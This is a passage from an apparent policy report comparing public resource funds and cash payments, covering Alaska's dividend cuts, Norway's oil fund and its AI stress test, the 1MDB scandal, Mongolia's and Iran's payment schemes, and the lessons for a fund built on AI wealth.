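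Demand for large dividends can also be a reason to spend the fund rather than preserve it. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising full dividends. In 2021 he proposed splitting the draw equally between dividends and services, which would have left a large deficit, and wanted to take an extra $3 billion from the fund, according to Alaska Public Media's *New proposal from Gov. Dunleavy would put PFD in constitution* (2021). The state never paid the full formula amount during his two terms.

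### The cuts as a tax

Matthew Berman, the economist who estimated the dividend's effect on poverty, has called cutting the dividend "the most regressive tax ever proposed". A regressive tax takes a larger share of income from poor people than from rich ones. The 2026 shortfall was about $2,700 per recipient, which before federal tax is 13.5% of a $20,000 income but 1.35% of a $200,000 income. A couple with three children lost five times as much as a single person.

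Berman's colleagues at the University of Alaska Anchorage compared several ways for the state to raise money. Keithley (2026) used their estimates in *Does "Pro-Math" mean "Pro-Wealthy"?* to work out who would pay if Alaska raised $500 million. Cutting dividends by that amount would cost the poorest fifth of households 5.03% of their income, the middle fifth 1.74% and the richest fifth 0.62%. A flat tax on all income would cost every group 1.20%.

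Some defenders of the cuts reply, correctly, that they keep money in Alaska, because about 14% of each dividend goes to the federal government in tax. But Alaskans still bear the other 86% of each cut. Tourists and seasonal workers would pay part of a sales tax, and Keithley reports that charging higher rates in summer could reduce residents' share of the tax to 68%.

Carolyn Hall, a state representative who wants to pause the dividend, disputes that Alaskans have a right to it. She argues that legislators created it by an ordinary law, while the constitution requires the state to provide schools, public health and a university. On this view, the fund's income is public money, and spending it on services takes nothing from people. In practice, a family that expected the formula amount is short by the same sum whether or not the cut is called a tax.

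Hall's stronger argument is that dividends leave less money for public services. In the 2026 budget year, Alaska allocated $685 million to dividends and $180 million to its capital budget, which pays for construction and repairs. The state has $2.4 billion of overdue maintenance, including $1.5 billion at the university. Hall showed, using a chart from the legislature's finance staff, that a full dividend under the governor's proposed 2027 budget would leave nothing for most state departments, including the courts and public safety. She also acknowledged that the dividend reduces poverty and that ending it without a replacement would do harm.

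Keithley's figures compare ways of raising a fixed amount and leave out the benefits of spending it, so they don't rebut this argument. If the state paid for larger dividends by closing schools, poor families could lose more than they gained. Hall's chart is also limited, because it assumes that the state raises no new revenue. Alaska has no statewide income or sales tax. In January 2026 Dunleavy proposed a 4% summer sales tax, which the Juneau Empire (2026) described as the first statewide general tax since 1980. Stapp said his Republican colleagues, including some who publicly champion the full dividend, hated the governor's tax plan.

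That leaves cutting the dividend as the easiest choice. A new tax needs a majority to vote for something unpopular and a governor to sign it, while legislators can cut the dividend just by approving less than the formula gives. Even Stapp has supported cuts. He told the forum that he received furious messages after a vote to set the 2026 payment at $1,500, the most he thought the state could afford. The legislature later set it even lower. He also recalled a constituent who asked why his child's school was closing if legislators had taken the dividend to pay for education.

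### Protecting the payment as well as the fund

The amendment that has come closest to passing would merge the fund's two accounts and write a limit on the yearly draw into the constitution. Legislators could not empty the reserve, because it would no longer be a separate account, and the fund would not depend on them to protect it against inflation. Rodell said the plan had come within one vote of reaching the ballot. APFC (2025) reports that its trustees support the plan and that the legislature would still decide the dividend.

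*The fiscal amendment* (Keithley, 2026) opposes the merger on its own, arguing that it would let the state keep drawing money when earnings fell short by using savings that the constitution now puts off limits. This would make the budget's income more reliable without giving dividend recipients any new right to a share of it.

Dunleavy's 2026 amendment would have gone much further, reserving half of each year's draw for dividends from 2028. The Peninsula Clarion's *Dunleavy writing constitutional checks he can't cover* (2026) put the result at about $3,300 per person and argued that the state couldn't afford it. Half of the current draw is $2 billion, compared with about $720 million for the 2026 payments, so the state would have needed nearly $1.3 billion more a year from taxes or cuts to services. In 2022, a House committee considered a weaker version that would have required legislators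 to pay dividends under a formula set by ordinary law, but a majority could still have rewritten the formula.

The lesson for a new fund is that its founders must protect the payment separately from the savings. To give people a secure claim, they need to write down what share recipients get and whether a legislature or governor can withhold it. They must do this early, because the money soon acquires other uses. In Alaska, supporters of a constitutional dividend block any amendment that leaves it out, and opponents block any that includes it, according to the journalist Larry Persily, who also spoke at the forum. Neither side has the two-thirds vote it needs to pass an amendment.

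In June 2026, when he was running for governor again, Walker proposed ending the dividend with a final payment of $10,000 per person, according to *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program* (Stone, 2026). For 600,000 people that would cost $6 billion, and each would receive about as much as eight years of payments at the 2026 level.

In November, voters instead elected Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, a Democrat and former legislator (Stone, 2026, *Alaska elects Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins governor*). He plans to seek an amendment on the fund, and has said he would consider putting the dividend in the constitution as part of a wider deal that also rewrites the formula and raises new revenue. In 2021 he helped lead a bipartisan group of legislators that recommended working towards an equal split of the draw.

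He has been less clear about where the revenue would come from. In August he said that broad taxes had to be part of the discussion, but by October he was sceptical of a sales tax and wanted to hear from legislators before taking a position on an income tax. According to earlier estimates of similar measures, the two business tax changes he still backed would raise up to $165 million a year, less than a tenth of the $1.8 billion needed to pay the full formula amount.

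## Norway's fund: public wealth without personal payments

Norway has more than three times as much public oil wealth per person as Alaska, and pays none of it out as a dividend. Its Government Pension Fund Global, usually called the oil fund, held 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is about $2.3 trillion, or $410,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people. Money from the fund goes into the national budget, so Norwegians receive it as hospitals, schools, pensions and lower taxes.

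### From the oil fields to the budget

The Norwegian state taxes oil companies' profits at 78%, owns shares of many fields directly and holds two-thirds of Equinor, the largest producer. All of its net income from these sources goes into the fund. Parliament passes a budget that spends more than the state's other revenue, and a transfer from the fund covers the difference.

In practice, the state transfers only the difference between its oil revenue and the budget gap, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments*. If oil brought in 600 billion kroner and the gap was 500 billion, the state would deposit 100 billion in the fund. In 2025 it deposited 327 billion. The fund's accounts therefore show only 687 billion kroner in withdrawals since 1996, even though the budget has used far more oil money than that.

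In 2001 politicians agreed on a guideline that the transfer should, over time, match the fund's expected return after inflation. They first estimated that return at 4% of the fund's value a year and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. At the fund's September value, 3% is 660 billion kroner, or about $12,000 per Norwegian. The transfer pays for roughly a quarter of government spending.

A state that spends only its fund's real return can keep doing so after the oil runs out. The guideline also limits how much oil money enters Norway's small economy at once. Too much would push up wages and the krone, making other exporters less competitive. From 1998 to mid-2026 the fund earned 4.5% a year after inflation and costs, so the 3% guideline has been cautious so far. Investment returns now account for two-thirds of the fund's value, and deposits minus withdrawals for a quarter. The main argument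 against saving so much is that it transfers money from today's Norwegians to later ones, who will probably be richer.

No constitutional rule protects these arrangements. Parliament has to approve each transfer, and a simple majority could ignore the guideline. The guideline itself allows larger transfers in a recession and smaller ones in a boom, and in 2020, during the pandemic, the state withdrew about 300 billion kroner. But when politicians changed the percentage, they lowered it. Alaska's legislators, by contrast, have repeatedly set aside their own formula.

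### Services or cash

By law, the fund exists to help the government save for future spending, so Norwegians have never had a personal share to claim. If the government paid out the full 3% in cash, a family of four would get about $49,000 a year, but the government would have to raise taxes or cut services by the same total amount. If it raised income taxes, most low earners would still be better off, because they would receive more in cash than they paid in extra tax. Cutting services would hurt the sick, the old and parents of young children, who use those services most.

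The best argument for services is that people's needs are very unequal. A healthy person may cost the health service almost nothing in a year, while a cancer patient costs many times $12,000. If both received an equal payment instead, the patient would need insurance to cover the rest.

The budget also pays for cash benefits, mostly according to need. A Norwegian who loses a job can usually claim about 62% of past earnings, up to a ceiling, for as long as two years. Someone who earned $60,000 would get about $37,000 a year, three times an equal share of the 3%. For a worker displaced by AI, this is much better than a dividend at first, but worse if the occupation has disappeared and the benefit runs out, or if the person never earned enough to qualify.

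Cash gives people a choice and reaches those whom the rules of other programmes leave out. It also limits how much of the money can go to whichever public employees, regions or industries lobby best. Some Norwegian critics similarly complain that easy money has made the state careless about costs. These are reasons to pay at least part of the money directly, but they are weaker where public services already work well than where a new service might never reach the poor.

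Norway's fund, like the state funds of New Mexico and Wyoming, has lasted without paying a dividend that would give voters a reason to protect it. However, Norway had an honest civil service and a large welfare state before it had oil, and voters had grounds to trust that the savings would benefit them. A government without that record might find a dividend more useful.

### Keeping politicians away from the investments

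Insiders have looted state funds in several countries, including Malaysia. Norway makes this harder by dividing control. Parliament passes the law that governs the fund, and the Ministry of Finance sets the investment strategy. The central bank, Norges Bank, manages the money through a separate division and seeks the highest return it can within the ministry's limits, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Key figures*. A finance minister can change the strategy but can't order the managers to buy shares in a friend's company.

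The fund invests only outside Norway, so a politician can't use it to rescue a shipyard in a marginal constituency, and local businesses have little reason to lobby for its money. But Norwegian companies get no capital from it, even when they would be good investments.

It also spreads its money thinly. trend's *Norwegens Staatsfonds mit Milliardenverlust* (2026) reports that the fund owns shares in about 7,100 companies and holds 1.5% of all listed shares in the world. It may not hold more than 10% of the voting shares in any one company, so it can't take control of a business and hand out the jobs. Most of its purchases follow an index, a list of companies weighted mainly by market value. Since 1998 its return has beaten the index by only 0.24 percentage points a year, which suggests that the managers' choices play a small part. Running the fund cost 0.04% of its value over the year to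 June 2026, so there is little to be made from inflated fees.

Anyone can look up what the fund owns and how it votes. In the first half of 2026 it voted on 75,757 resolutions at 6,899 shareholder meetings. Publishing its holdings would make a large theft difficult to hide, because outsiders could compare the list with the companies' own records, but it doesn't prevent bad investments.

### The dispute over ethical exclusions

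The remaining safeguard has largely stopped working. For two decades Norway barred the fund from investing in companies that made certain products, such as nuclear weapons and tobacco, or that contributed to serious abuses. An independent council on ethics investigated companies and recommended exclusions, and in recent years Norges Bank made the final decision. These rules were meant to prevent the public from profiting from serious wrongdoing and to keep ministers out of individual cases.

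In August 2025 the fund excluded the American manufacturer Caterpillar over Israel's use of the company's bulldozers in Gaza and the West Bank. The US State Department objected. That November the Norwegian parliament suspended the ethics council's recommendations while a committee reviewed the rules. Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister, had warned that the rules could force the fund to sell some of the world's largest technology companies because they provide services to the Israeli government.

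ICAN Norge's *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?*, a timeline by a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, complains that parliament skipped the usual committee stage. It adds that the interim rules prevent the fund from excluding any company on ethical grounds.

In October 2026, the review committee recommended allowing investment in some companies tied to nuclear weapons. It also recommended giving Norges Bank more responsibility for following up on companies, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). Norway's News in English called the reaction "swift and furious" in *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026). Amnesty International France warns in *Norvège. Des modifications du cadre éthique du fonds souverain* that the proposals could weaken independent oversight of human rights and make the fund less transparent.

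In *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?* ("Are we rewarding the bully in the White House?"), Schjerva (2026) argues that Google, Microsoft, Tesla and other large technology companies could in effect be mostly safe from exclusion.

A majority in parliament quickly removed a 20-year-old safeguard after pressure from a foreign government. It made the decision in public, and nobody has diverted the fund's money, so this isn't capture in the usual sense. There is also a reasonable argument for the change, since a fund that had to sell its largest holdings would no longer own a broad share of the world economy. But investing abroad, which protects the fund from lobbying at home, also puts its assets within reach of other states. Norges Bank's *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index*, a September 2026 letter to the ministry, cites an expert council's warning that in the most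 extreme case the fund could face confiscation.

### What a fall in AI shares would cost

The fund's value has fluctuated even though it owns shares in 7,100 companies. It lost 23.3% in 2008 and 14.1% in 2022, when bonds fell along with shares. In each case it made up most of the loss the following year, so Norway has never had to manage the fund through a long slump.

In June 2026, shares made up 72.1% of the fund, and technology companies made up 32.2% of those shares, so about 23% of the fund was in technology shares. This is only a rough measure of its exposure to AI, because some technology companies have little to do with AI, and investors also value companies in other industries on the expectation that AI will raise their profits. Nicolai Tangen, who runs the fund, says in Digi.no's *Tangen* that companies used to face different risks, but a single shock could now hurt many of them.

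The fund's managers estimate the damage each year. For Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing*, they assumed that spending on AI fails to make the economy more productive. Investors then expect lower profits and demand a higher return for holding shares, and the losses spread as people feel poorer and credit becomes harder to get. Central banks cut interest rates, which raises the value of bonds. Applied to the portfolio at the end of 2025, the results were:

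| | Value before | Change | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 14,844bn kroner | −53% | −7,888bn kroner |
| Bonds | 5,655bn kroner | +10% | +582bn kroner |
| Property and infrastructure | 853bn kroner | −16% | −133bn kroner |
| Whole fund | 21,286bn kroner | −35% | −7,439bn kroner |

A similar test a year earlier gave a loss of 18%. The estimate nearly doubled to 35% because markets had become more concentrated and the managers assumed a wider crash. They chose the scenario for its severity and give no probability for it, so the figure is not a forecast. It is also not a worst case, because a test in which the world splits into rival trading blocs produced a 37% loss, and the managers warn that the two scenarios could happen together.

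If the fund fell 35% from its September 2026 value, 3% of it would be 429 billion kroner instead of 660 billion, a difference of about $4,300 per Norwegian. A weaker krone could reduce the loss, as it has in some past crises, because the fund's foreign assets would then be worth more in kroner.

Korinek and Lockwood's argument that public shareholdings insure people against AI is only partly reassuring here. If AI disappoints, fewer workers lose their jobs to it, so people need the payments less. But a crash on this scale would probably cause a recession, which would also put people out of work.

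Norges Bank nevertheless advises against limits on how much the fund can hold in one company or sector. Limits by sector would miss AI companies classified in other sectors, and a company could escape a limit on its size by splitting in two. The bank also calculated that tighter limits on individual companies would have lowered returns since 1994. This is weak evidence about how such limits would perform in the next crash, because the largest companies did unusually well over that period. The bank notes that about a decade of poor returns followed similar peaks in US market concentration in the late 1960s and around 2000.

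### Three payout rules after a crash

Suppose a fund has been worth 100 for years and pays out 4 at the start of each year. It then loses 40%, slightly more than in the AI stress test, and the next payment comes out of the remaining 60. Over the next five years its investments grow by 10.8% a year, just enough to turn 60 back into 100 if the fund paid nothing out.

The fund could pay 4% of its current value, 4% of its average value over the past five years, or a fixed sum of 4.

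| | 4% of current value | 4% of five-year average | Fixed sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment before the crash | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Year 1 | 2.40 | 3.68 | 4.00 |
| Year 2 | 2.55 | 3.38 | 4.00 |
| Year 3 | 2.71 | 3.10 | 4.00 |
| Year 4 | 2.88 | 2.85 | 4.00 |
| Year 5 | 3.07 | 2.64 | 4.00 |
| Total paid | 13.6 | 15.7 | 20.0 |
| Fund after five years | 81.5 | 78.1 | 72.5 |

The fund doesn't get back to 100 under any of the rules, because the returns that would normally have replaced the payments went into making up the loss.

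For someone living on a payment of $20,000 a year, the current-value rule would cut it to $12,000 at once. Averaging would cut it to $18,400 in the first year, which would give the recipient time to find work or move somewhere cheaper. But the payment would keep falling for four more years, to about $13,200, while markets were rising. Recipients might find this hard to accept, and politicians would be under pressure to override the rule.

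The fixed sum protects recipients completely for those five years, but the fund would now be paying out 5.5% of its value each year. Even if returns went back to their old level, it would run out of money about 32 years later. The fund would do much worse if its investments earned nothing for ten years after the crash, because the payments would use up 40 of the remaining 60.

Tangen warns in Chief Investment Officer's *Norges Bank CEO Warns Disasters, Crises Could Wipe Out $2.4T SWF* that a slump of that length, a "lost decade," would be the ultimate test of Norway's model. Transfers from the fund would shrink just as tax revenue fell and unemployment benefits cost more, and the government would be tempted to overspend.

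A separate cash reserve could keep payments steady while making the fund safer. In the example, the fund could follow the current-value rule while the reserve topped up each payment to 4. The top-ups would total 6.4 over five years, or about a year and a half of normal payments. The payment would still have to fall by 18% afterwards, because the fund would be permanently smaller.

Norway's guideline is closest to the current-value rule, but it lets the government spread the effect of a large change in the fund's value over several years. The government can also borrow, raise taxes or delay spending, so a bad year in the markets doesn't immediately reduce anyone's income. A fund that paid people directly would need to build that protection into its payout rule or its reserves.

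### What other countries can't copy

The Norwegian state owned the oil under its seabed before any company pumped it. It decided who could drill, and it could impose a very high tax because the companies couldn't move the oil to another country. They kept investing because they could deduct their costs from their taxable profits, so the state in effect bore most of those costs. No government owns AI in this way. To share in the gains, a government would have to tax companies that can shift their profits abroad, buy shares at market prices or persuade the owners to give some up. This is harder for most countries because the leading companies are in the United States or China.

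The oil fund also reduced Norway's dependence on a single industry by turning income from oil into shares in thousands of unrelated companies. A public fund that received shares in AI companies and kept them would depend on one industry. To diversify as Norway did, it would have to sell most of those shares and buy others, giving up some of the gains if AI did as well as its developers expect.

Norway also had time to build its fund. Companies found its first large oil field in 1969, and for more than two decades the state spent its oil income as it arrived. The state made its first deposit into the fund in 1996 and adopted the spending guideline in 2001, when the fund held only about 600 billion kroner. The fund could then grow because nobody was living on payments from it. Workers who lose their jobs to AI in the next few years couldn't wait that long for payments.

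To match Norway's fund per person, the United States would need a fund of about $140 trillion. That is more than the value of all the world's listed companies, which is roughly $110 trillion. This estimate comes from Norway's shares, which are worth around $1.7 trillion and make up 1.5% of the world total.

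## State funds and payments that failed: Malaysia, Mongolia and Iran

Malaysia's state fund, 1MDB, borrowed heavily from the start and gave the prime minister the final say, and insiders took billions of dollars from it. Norway, by contrast, saved oil money it had already received and kept politicians out of individual investment decisions. Mongolia's payments to its citizens failed because politicians promised more than the country's mines were earning, and Iran's failed because inflation destroyed the value of a fixed monthly sum.

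### Malaysia: theft from a borrowed fund

1Malaysia Development Berhad, or 1MDB, began in February 2009 as an investment company for the state of Terengganu. The federal Ministry of Finance took it over in July, soon after Najib Razak became prime minister. 1MDB's official purpose was to develop the economy by attracting foreign investment.

The company had no oil surplus to invest, so it borrowed. In April 2009 Najib got cabinet approval for a federal guarantee on up to RM5 billion (about $1.4 billion) of loans, according to Bernama's *Najib Had Direct Interest In 1MDB Since TIA Days* (2025). A government guarantee gives lenders much less reason to check whether a project will earn enough to repay the loan.

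By January 2016, 1MDB's debt had grown to RM50 billion. The Edge Financial Daily (2016) reported that the company had spent RM3.3 billion on interest in a single year and was taking out new loans to pay the interest on old ones. The Nation's *Malaysian government exposed to 1MDB risk, says PAC* put the government's exposure at RM20.31 billion ($5 billion). Only RM5.8 billion of this was in guaranteed loans. Most of the rest came from a "letter of support", a promise that the government would step in if 1MDB couldn't pay its bondholders.

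Under Article 117 of its company rules, 1MDB reported only to the prime minister and needed his approval for major decisions, whereas other companies owned by the Ministry of Finance reported to the finance minister. Najib, the prime minister, was also finance minister and chaired the fund's advisory board, so there was no separate finance minister who might have objected to his instructions. The board of directors had less control than it appeared to, because managers hid information from it and made large payments without its approval.

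The main transactions had plausible business purposes:

| Year | Stated purpose | What happened to the money |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $1 billion joint venture with the oil company PetroSaudi | $700 million went to Good Star, a company registered in the Seychelles |
| 2012 | RM4.24 billion deposit for an Abu Dhabi state company that had helped to guarantee 1MDB's bonds | It reportedly went to a British Virgin Islands company with almost the same name as one of the state company's subsidiaries |
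| 2013 | $3 billion of bonds for a joint venture with Abu Dhabi | $1.75 billion went into a portfolio at a Swiss bank; a court later linked Najib's approvals to RM2.08 billion in his own account |

Najib approved the letter of support for the 2013 bonds on 14 March. The court convicted him on a charge covering money he obtained between 22 March and 10 April.

An auditor gives the public little protection if the client can replace it for asking questions. Three of the world's four largest accounting firms audited 1MDB in turn. According to The Edge Financial Daily (2018), the company dismissed Ernst & Young in September 2010 after it refused to sign the accounts without seeing documents about the PetroSaudi deal. KPMG replaced it and signed three years of accounts. When KPMG asked for proof of another investment's value, 1MDB dismissed it too and hired Deloitte.

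Malaysia's Auditor-General, who examines public spending, also investigated, but the government classified the report as a state secret. It became public only in May 2018, after Najib's coalition lost an election. The next month KPMG told 1MDB that nobody should rely on the accounts it had signed, because managers had withheld documents. KPMG and Deloitte later agreed to pay Malaysia about $80 million each. KPMG's payment was more than 800 times its audit fees, according to *KPMG to pay RM333 mln to Malaysian govt in 1MDB settlement*, from Malaysia's Ministry of Finance.

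The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Recovers an Additional $20M in Misappropriated 1MDB Funds* puts the total taken from 1MDB between 2009 and 2015 at more than $4.5 billion, roughly $150 for each Malaysian. The department alleges that senior 1MDB officials took it with associates including Jho Low, a financier with no official position at the fund. Some of the money paid for a 300-foot yacht, paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and the production company behind *The Wolf of Wall Street*. By June 2024 the United States had returned or helped return about $1.4 billion. The theft was especially costly for Malaysians because 1MDB had borrowed the money and still owed it to its lenders.

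Najib says that Low and the fund's managers misled him. In December 2025 the High Court convicted him on all 25 charges of abuse of power and money laundering, sentenced him to 15 years in prison and fined him RM11.387 billion, about $2.8 billion. The judge found that Low had acted as Najib's intermediary, as The Star reports in *Najib no country bumpkin, improbable he was deceived, says Justice Sequerah* (2026).

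Najib has been in prison since 2022 for an earlier conviction linked to 1MDB, and Malaysia's king halved that 12-year sentence in 2024. The Straits Times' *Malaysia court denies ex-PM Najib Razak’s request to suspend 15-year jail term* (2026) reports that a second royal pardon, in September 2026, will let him serve the rest of that sentence at home once he pays a fine of RM50 million. The 15-year term starts in August 2028. In October a judge refused to suspend it while he appeals. Free Malaysia Today's *Najib peroleh lanjutan 90 hari untuk fail petisyen rayuan kes 1MDB* (2026) reports that on 2 December the Court of Appeal gave his lawyers another 90 days to file their petition. Low is still a fugitive.

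### Mongolia: promises ahead of revenue

Mongolia has some of the world's largest copper and gold reserves and about 3.5 million people. In the 2004 election, its political parties began competing for votes by promising cash payments for children and newlyweds. The Natural Resource Governance Institute's *Mining Lessons From Mongolia’s Many Revenue-Sharing Experiments* recounts that by 2008 the Democratic Party was promising every citizen 1 million tugrugs, about $860 at the time. The Mongolian People's Party called this unaffordable and then offered 1.5 million. Neither party made clear whether it would pay people once or repeatedly, or even whether it would pay in cash.

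The two parties formed a coalition government as the financial crisis pushed down mineral prices, and they postponed the payments. When mining investment recovered, they set up the Human Development Fund to collect mining revenue and pay it out. *Financing social protection through taxation of natural resources* (2016), a note by the UN's International Labour Organization, puts the 2010 payment at 120,000 tugrugs ($89) per person. The fund then paid 21,000 tugrugs a month. At that rate, it would have taken almost six years to pay the 1.5 million tugrugs that voters were promised in 2008.

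Even this was more than the mines could support. In 2012 the fund's spending equalled as much as 18% of all government revenue, about twice what it collected from mining. Borrowing covered the difference, some of it through Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi, the state company that manages a huge coal deposit. The company spent years repaying its debt out of exports to China. In effect, Mongolians received some of the coal income early, which left the company with less to pay them later.

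The payments to all citizens stopped after the 2012 election, and the government went back to paying only for children. When it closed the Human Development Fund in 2016, the fund owed 1.071 trillion tugrugs, equal to about a year and a half of payments to every citizen. The government transferred the debt to a new fund meant to save mining revenue for future generations. That fund didn't clear the debt until 2019.

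In *Resources-to-Cash*, Yeung and Howes (2015) judge Mongolia's scheme a failure overall but find that the payments significantly reduced poverty and inequality. The official poverty rate fell from 38.8% in 2010 to 21.6% in 2014. The cash can explain only part of this fall, since the economy grew by almost 14% a year from 2011 to 2013 and the universal payments ended in 2012.

The scheme also lost public support. On the development policy blog Devpolicy, Yeung and Howes cite polls on how Mongolia should use its mineral wealth. The share choosing direct payments fell from a peak of 25% to less than 10%, and people told the researchers that the scheme had been wasteful and an abuse of the political process. Alaska's dividend stayed popular for decades, so the idea of sharing resource income probably isn't what put Mongolians off. Parliament later banned parties from promising voters gifts or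 shares from mineral revenue, but the ban doesn't mention dividends, so parties can still promise higher ones from state companies.

Mongolia also gave people shares. In 2011 each citizen received 1,072 shares in Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi, and citizens' shares together made up 20% of the company. Citizens could sell only to the government, so brokers couldn't buy up the shares cheaply as they had in Russia. But politicians used buybacks as another way to hand out cash before elections. Elderly people got 1 million tugrugs for their shares shortly before the 2012 vote, and in 2016 anyone could sell a third of their holding for about 300,000. In 2020 the company announced a dividend of 96,480 tugrugs, or $34, for a full holding. At that rate, the 2016 price equaled about nine years of dividends on the shares sold, so selling was not clearly a bad deal.

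About a third of Mongolians still held all their shares at that point. Some had organised to demand open shareholder meetings and better information about the company. But the state kept almost 85% of the shares and continued to set the size of the dividend.

In April 2024 Mongolia's parliament passed a law creating a National Wealth Fund in three parts, for long-term savings, development projects and personal accounts. The accounts receive 34% of the dividends that state mining companies pay. According to the Ministry of Labour and Social Protection's *MNT 131 billion Allocated to Citizens’ Individual Savings Accounts*, the companies contributed 495.6 billion tugrugs for 2024, which the government divided among 3,565,966 citizens. The first half of 2025 brought another 131 billion. Together that is about 176,000 tugrugs ($50) per person. People can spend the money on health, education and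 housing but can't withdraw it to use as they like.

The accounts share out dividends that companies have already paid, so a fall in coal prices makes the credits smaller without creating a debt. This corrects the main mistake of the Human Development Fund. The Open Society Forum, a Mongolian policy organisation, is less confident. In *Law on the National Sovereign Wealth Fund and Its Implementation*, it says parliament passed the law hastily and points to several earlier public funds that failed. A government that wants larger credits before an election can still tell its mining companies to pay higher dividends and invest less.

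### Iran: a payment that kept its size and lost its value

For decades Iran sold petrol, gas, electricity and bread to its people at far below world market prices. Rich households gained most from cheap energy because they used more of it. In December 2010 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's government raised the prices sharply and, to compensate, began paying people 455,000 rials each a month, then worth about $45. It put the first payments into bank accounts before the increase but released them only when prices went up. More than 70 million people, in a population of about 75 million, eventually received the money.

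The payment was about 28% of the median household's income per person, large enough to make Iran a good place to test whether cash makes people stop working. Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei tested this in *Cash Transfers and Labor Supply* (2018), using surveys that followed the same households from before the payments began. They found no evidence that people worked fewer hours or left the labour force. Women and self-employed men seem to have worked somewhat more, possibly because the cash helped them buy tools or stock for a small business.

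Iran provides better evidence than Alaska about payments that cover a substantial part of living costs. But Iranians were also paying much more for fuel and bread, so most gained less than the 28% figure suggests. Higher prices could also have led some people to work more, hiding any fall in work caused by the cash. The study covers the early years, when the payment was worth most, but even then few people could have lived on it.

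Although the government kept paying, it didn't raise the basic amount for more than 11 years. The buying power of a fixed payment after *t* years is:

real value = payment / (1 + inflation rate)^t

At 24% annual inflation, close to Iran's average over the period, 455,000 rials would lose about nine tenths of their purchasing power in 11 years, buying only what 43,000 rials had bought at the start. The payment's dollar value fell even more steeply, to about $1.50 at the market exchange rate by early 2022.

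The scheme contributed to the inflation, because the payments cost more than the higher energy prices brought in and the government covered part of the gap with money from the central bank. International sanctions and the collapse of the rial probably contributed more. Inflation also undid the increase in fuel prices, the other half of the reform. The government had also fixed the new fuel prices in rials, so as other prices rose, petrol became cheap again in real terms and the savings meant to fund the payments shrank. When the government raised petrol prices again in November 2019, it promised extra payments to 60 million people, but protests broke out across the country and security forces killed hundreds of people.

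In May 2022 the government ended a cheap exchange rate for importers of basic foods and raised the payment to 3 or 4 million rials a month, depending on income, for all but the richest tenth. Since then it has relied increasingly on electronic vouchers. In January 2026, during another wave of protests over living costs, it announced credit of 10 million rials a month for each of about 80 million people. Unlike the original cash, the credit could be spent only on listed basic goods. It was 22 times the original payment in rials but was worth only about $7.

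### Governance scores and disclosure codes

Several organisations rate state funds on whether they publish accounts, have clear goals and are independent of politicians. The best-known code for the funds to follow is the Santiago Principles, voluntary practices that a group of governments and funds agreed on in 2008. Feldstein and Vittori (2025), in *Trump’s Sovereign Wealth Fund Brings High Stakes and Serious Risks*, argue that Congress should write these principles into any law creating a US fund.

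President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government set up Türkiye's fund in 2016 and gave it the state's holdings in two large banks, Turkish Airlines and other companies. Parliament and the public audit agencies lost oversight of these assets. The fund chose private auditors instead, and some of their reports were secret. Erdoğan made himself chairman, and the fund borrowed against the assets. Proper disclosure would at least have shown legislators how much debt it was taking on.

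However, it is hard to tell how much the codes help on their own. Norway's fund is open and well run, but Feldstein and Vittori themselves observe that funds usually reflect the quality of their governments. An honest government is more likely both to publish its accounts and to avoid misusing the money, so a link between high scores and low corruption doesn't show that disclosure prevents theft.

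Some funds and governments met the formal standards, but the problems continued. 1MDB had international auditors, which would have counted in its favour on a checklist. In 2010, Mongolia became fully compliant with the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, under which governments publish what they earn from oil and mining. That same year, its Human Development Fund started making payments it couldn't afford. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund scored 96% on a 2024 governance scoreboard by the data company Global SWF. Yet according to Feldstein and Vittori, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had overruled the fund's advisers to put $2 billion into the investment firm of Jared Kushner, Donald Trump's son-in-law.

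Disclosure helped when somebody could act on it. After Malaysia's new government released the Auditor-General's report, KPMG withdrew its support for the accounts, and prosecutors charged Najib. The report could have limited the losses if legislators had seen the evidence years earlier and been able to block new loans. A code can require a fund to publish a transaction, but someone outside the government's control also needs the power to stop it.

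### Spending AI profits before anyone earns them

A public fund for AI wealth might have very little money at first, and borrowing would be a quick way to start. Suppose a government borrowed $500 billion at 4% interest to buy shares in AI companies. It would owe $20 billion a year in interest, but fast-growing companies often reinvest their profits instead of paying dividends. The fund would then have to sell shares or borrow more to pay the interest, as 1MDB did. Outsiders would also find it hard to check the value of any shares in unlisted companies, as KPMG did at 1MDB. Founders could reduce these risks by requiring a legislative vote on every loan or guarantee, including informal ones such as letters of support, and by having an independent body appoint the auditor.

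Mongolia's mistake would be easier to repeat, because it requires no dishonesty. A candidate could promise every US resident $1,000 a year based on forecasts about AI. The payments would cost $340 billion a year. If AI income covered half of that, as mining revenue did in Mongolia in 2012, the government would borrow $680 billion over a four-year term. Interest at 4% would then cost about $80 a year per resident, and the next government would have to cut the payment or borrow more.

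A government can avoid this by paying out a fixed share of income the fund has already received, as Mongolia does now, but the first payments would be small. It could support displaced workers from ordinary taxes until the fund grew. Voters could then see what the support cost, but the support would depend on yearly budget decisions like those that have cut Alaska's dividend.

Inflation as high as Iran's is unlikely in a rich country, but ordinary inflation also adds up. At 3% a year, a yearly payment fixed at $1,000 would after 20 years buy only what $554 buys today. Raising the payment with prices would protect recipients, but the cost per person would reach $1,806 a year. A fund with reliable income could plan for that, but one that made the promise before it had any profits would owe more every year whether or not the profits came.

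## Cash-transfer trials in Kenya and the United States, and a Cherokee casino dividend

Economists studying Alaska and Iran had to estimate what would have happened without the payments. A randomised trial avoids this problem by choosing recipients by lottery, so that those who get the money and those who don't are alike, on average, at the start.

Most cash-transfer trials have taken place in poor countries, with good results. Knight (2026), in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*, reproduces the abstract of a review that pooled 115 studies of 72 unconditional programmes. On average, recipients ate better, kept more of their children in school, had more savings and worked more. In the largest recent US trial, however, recipients worked less.

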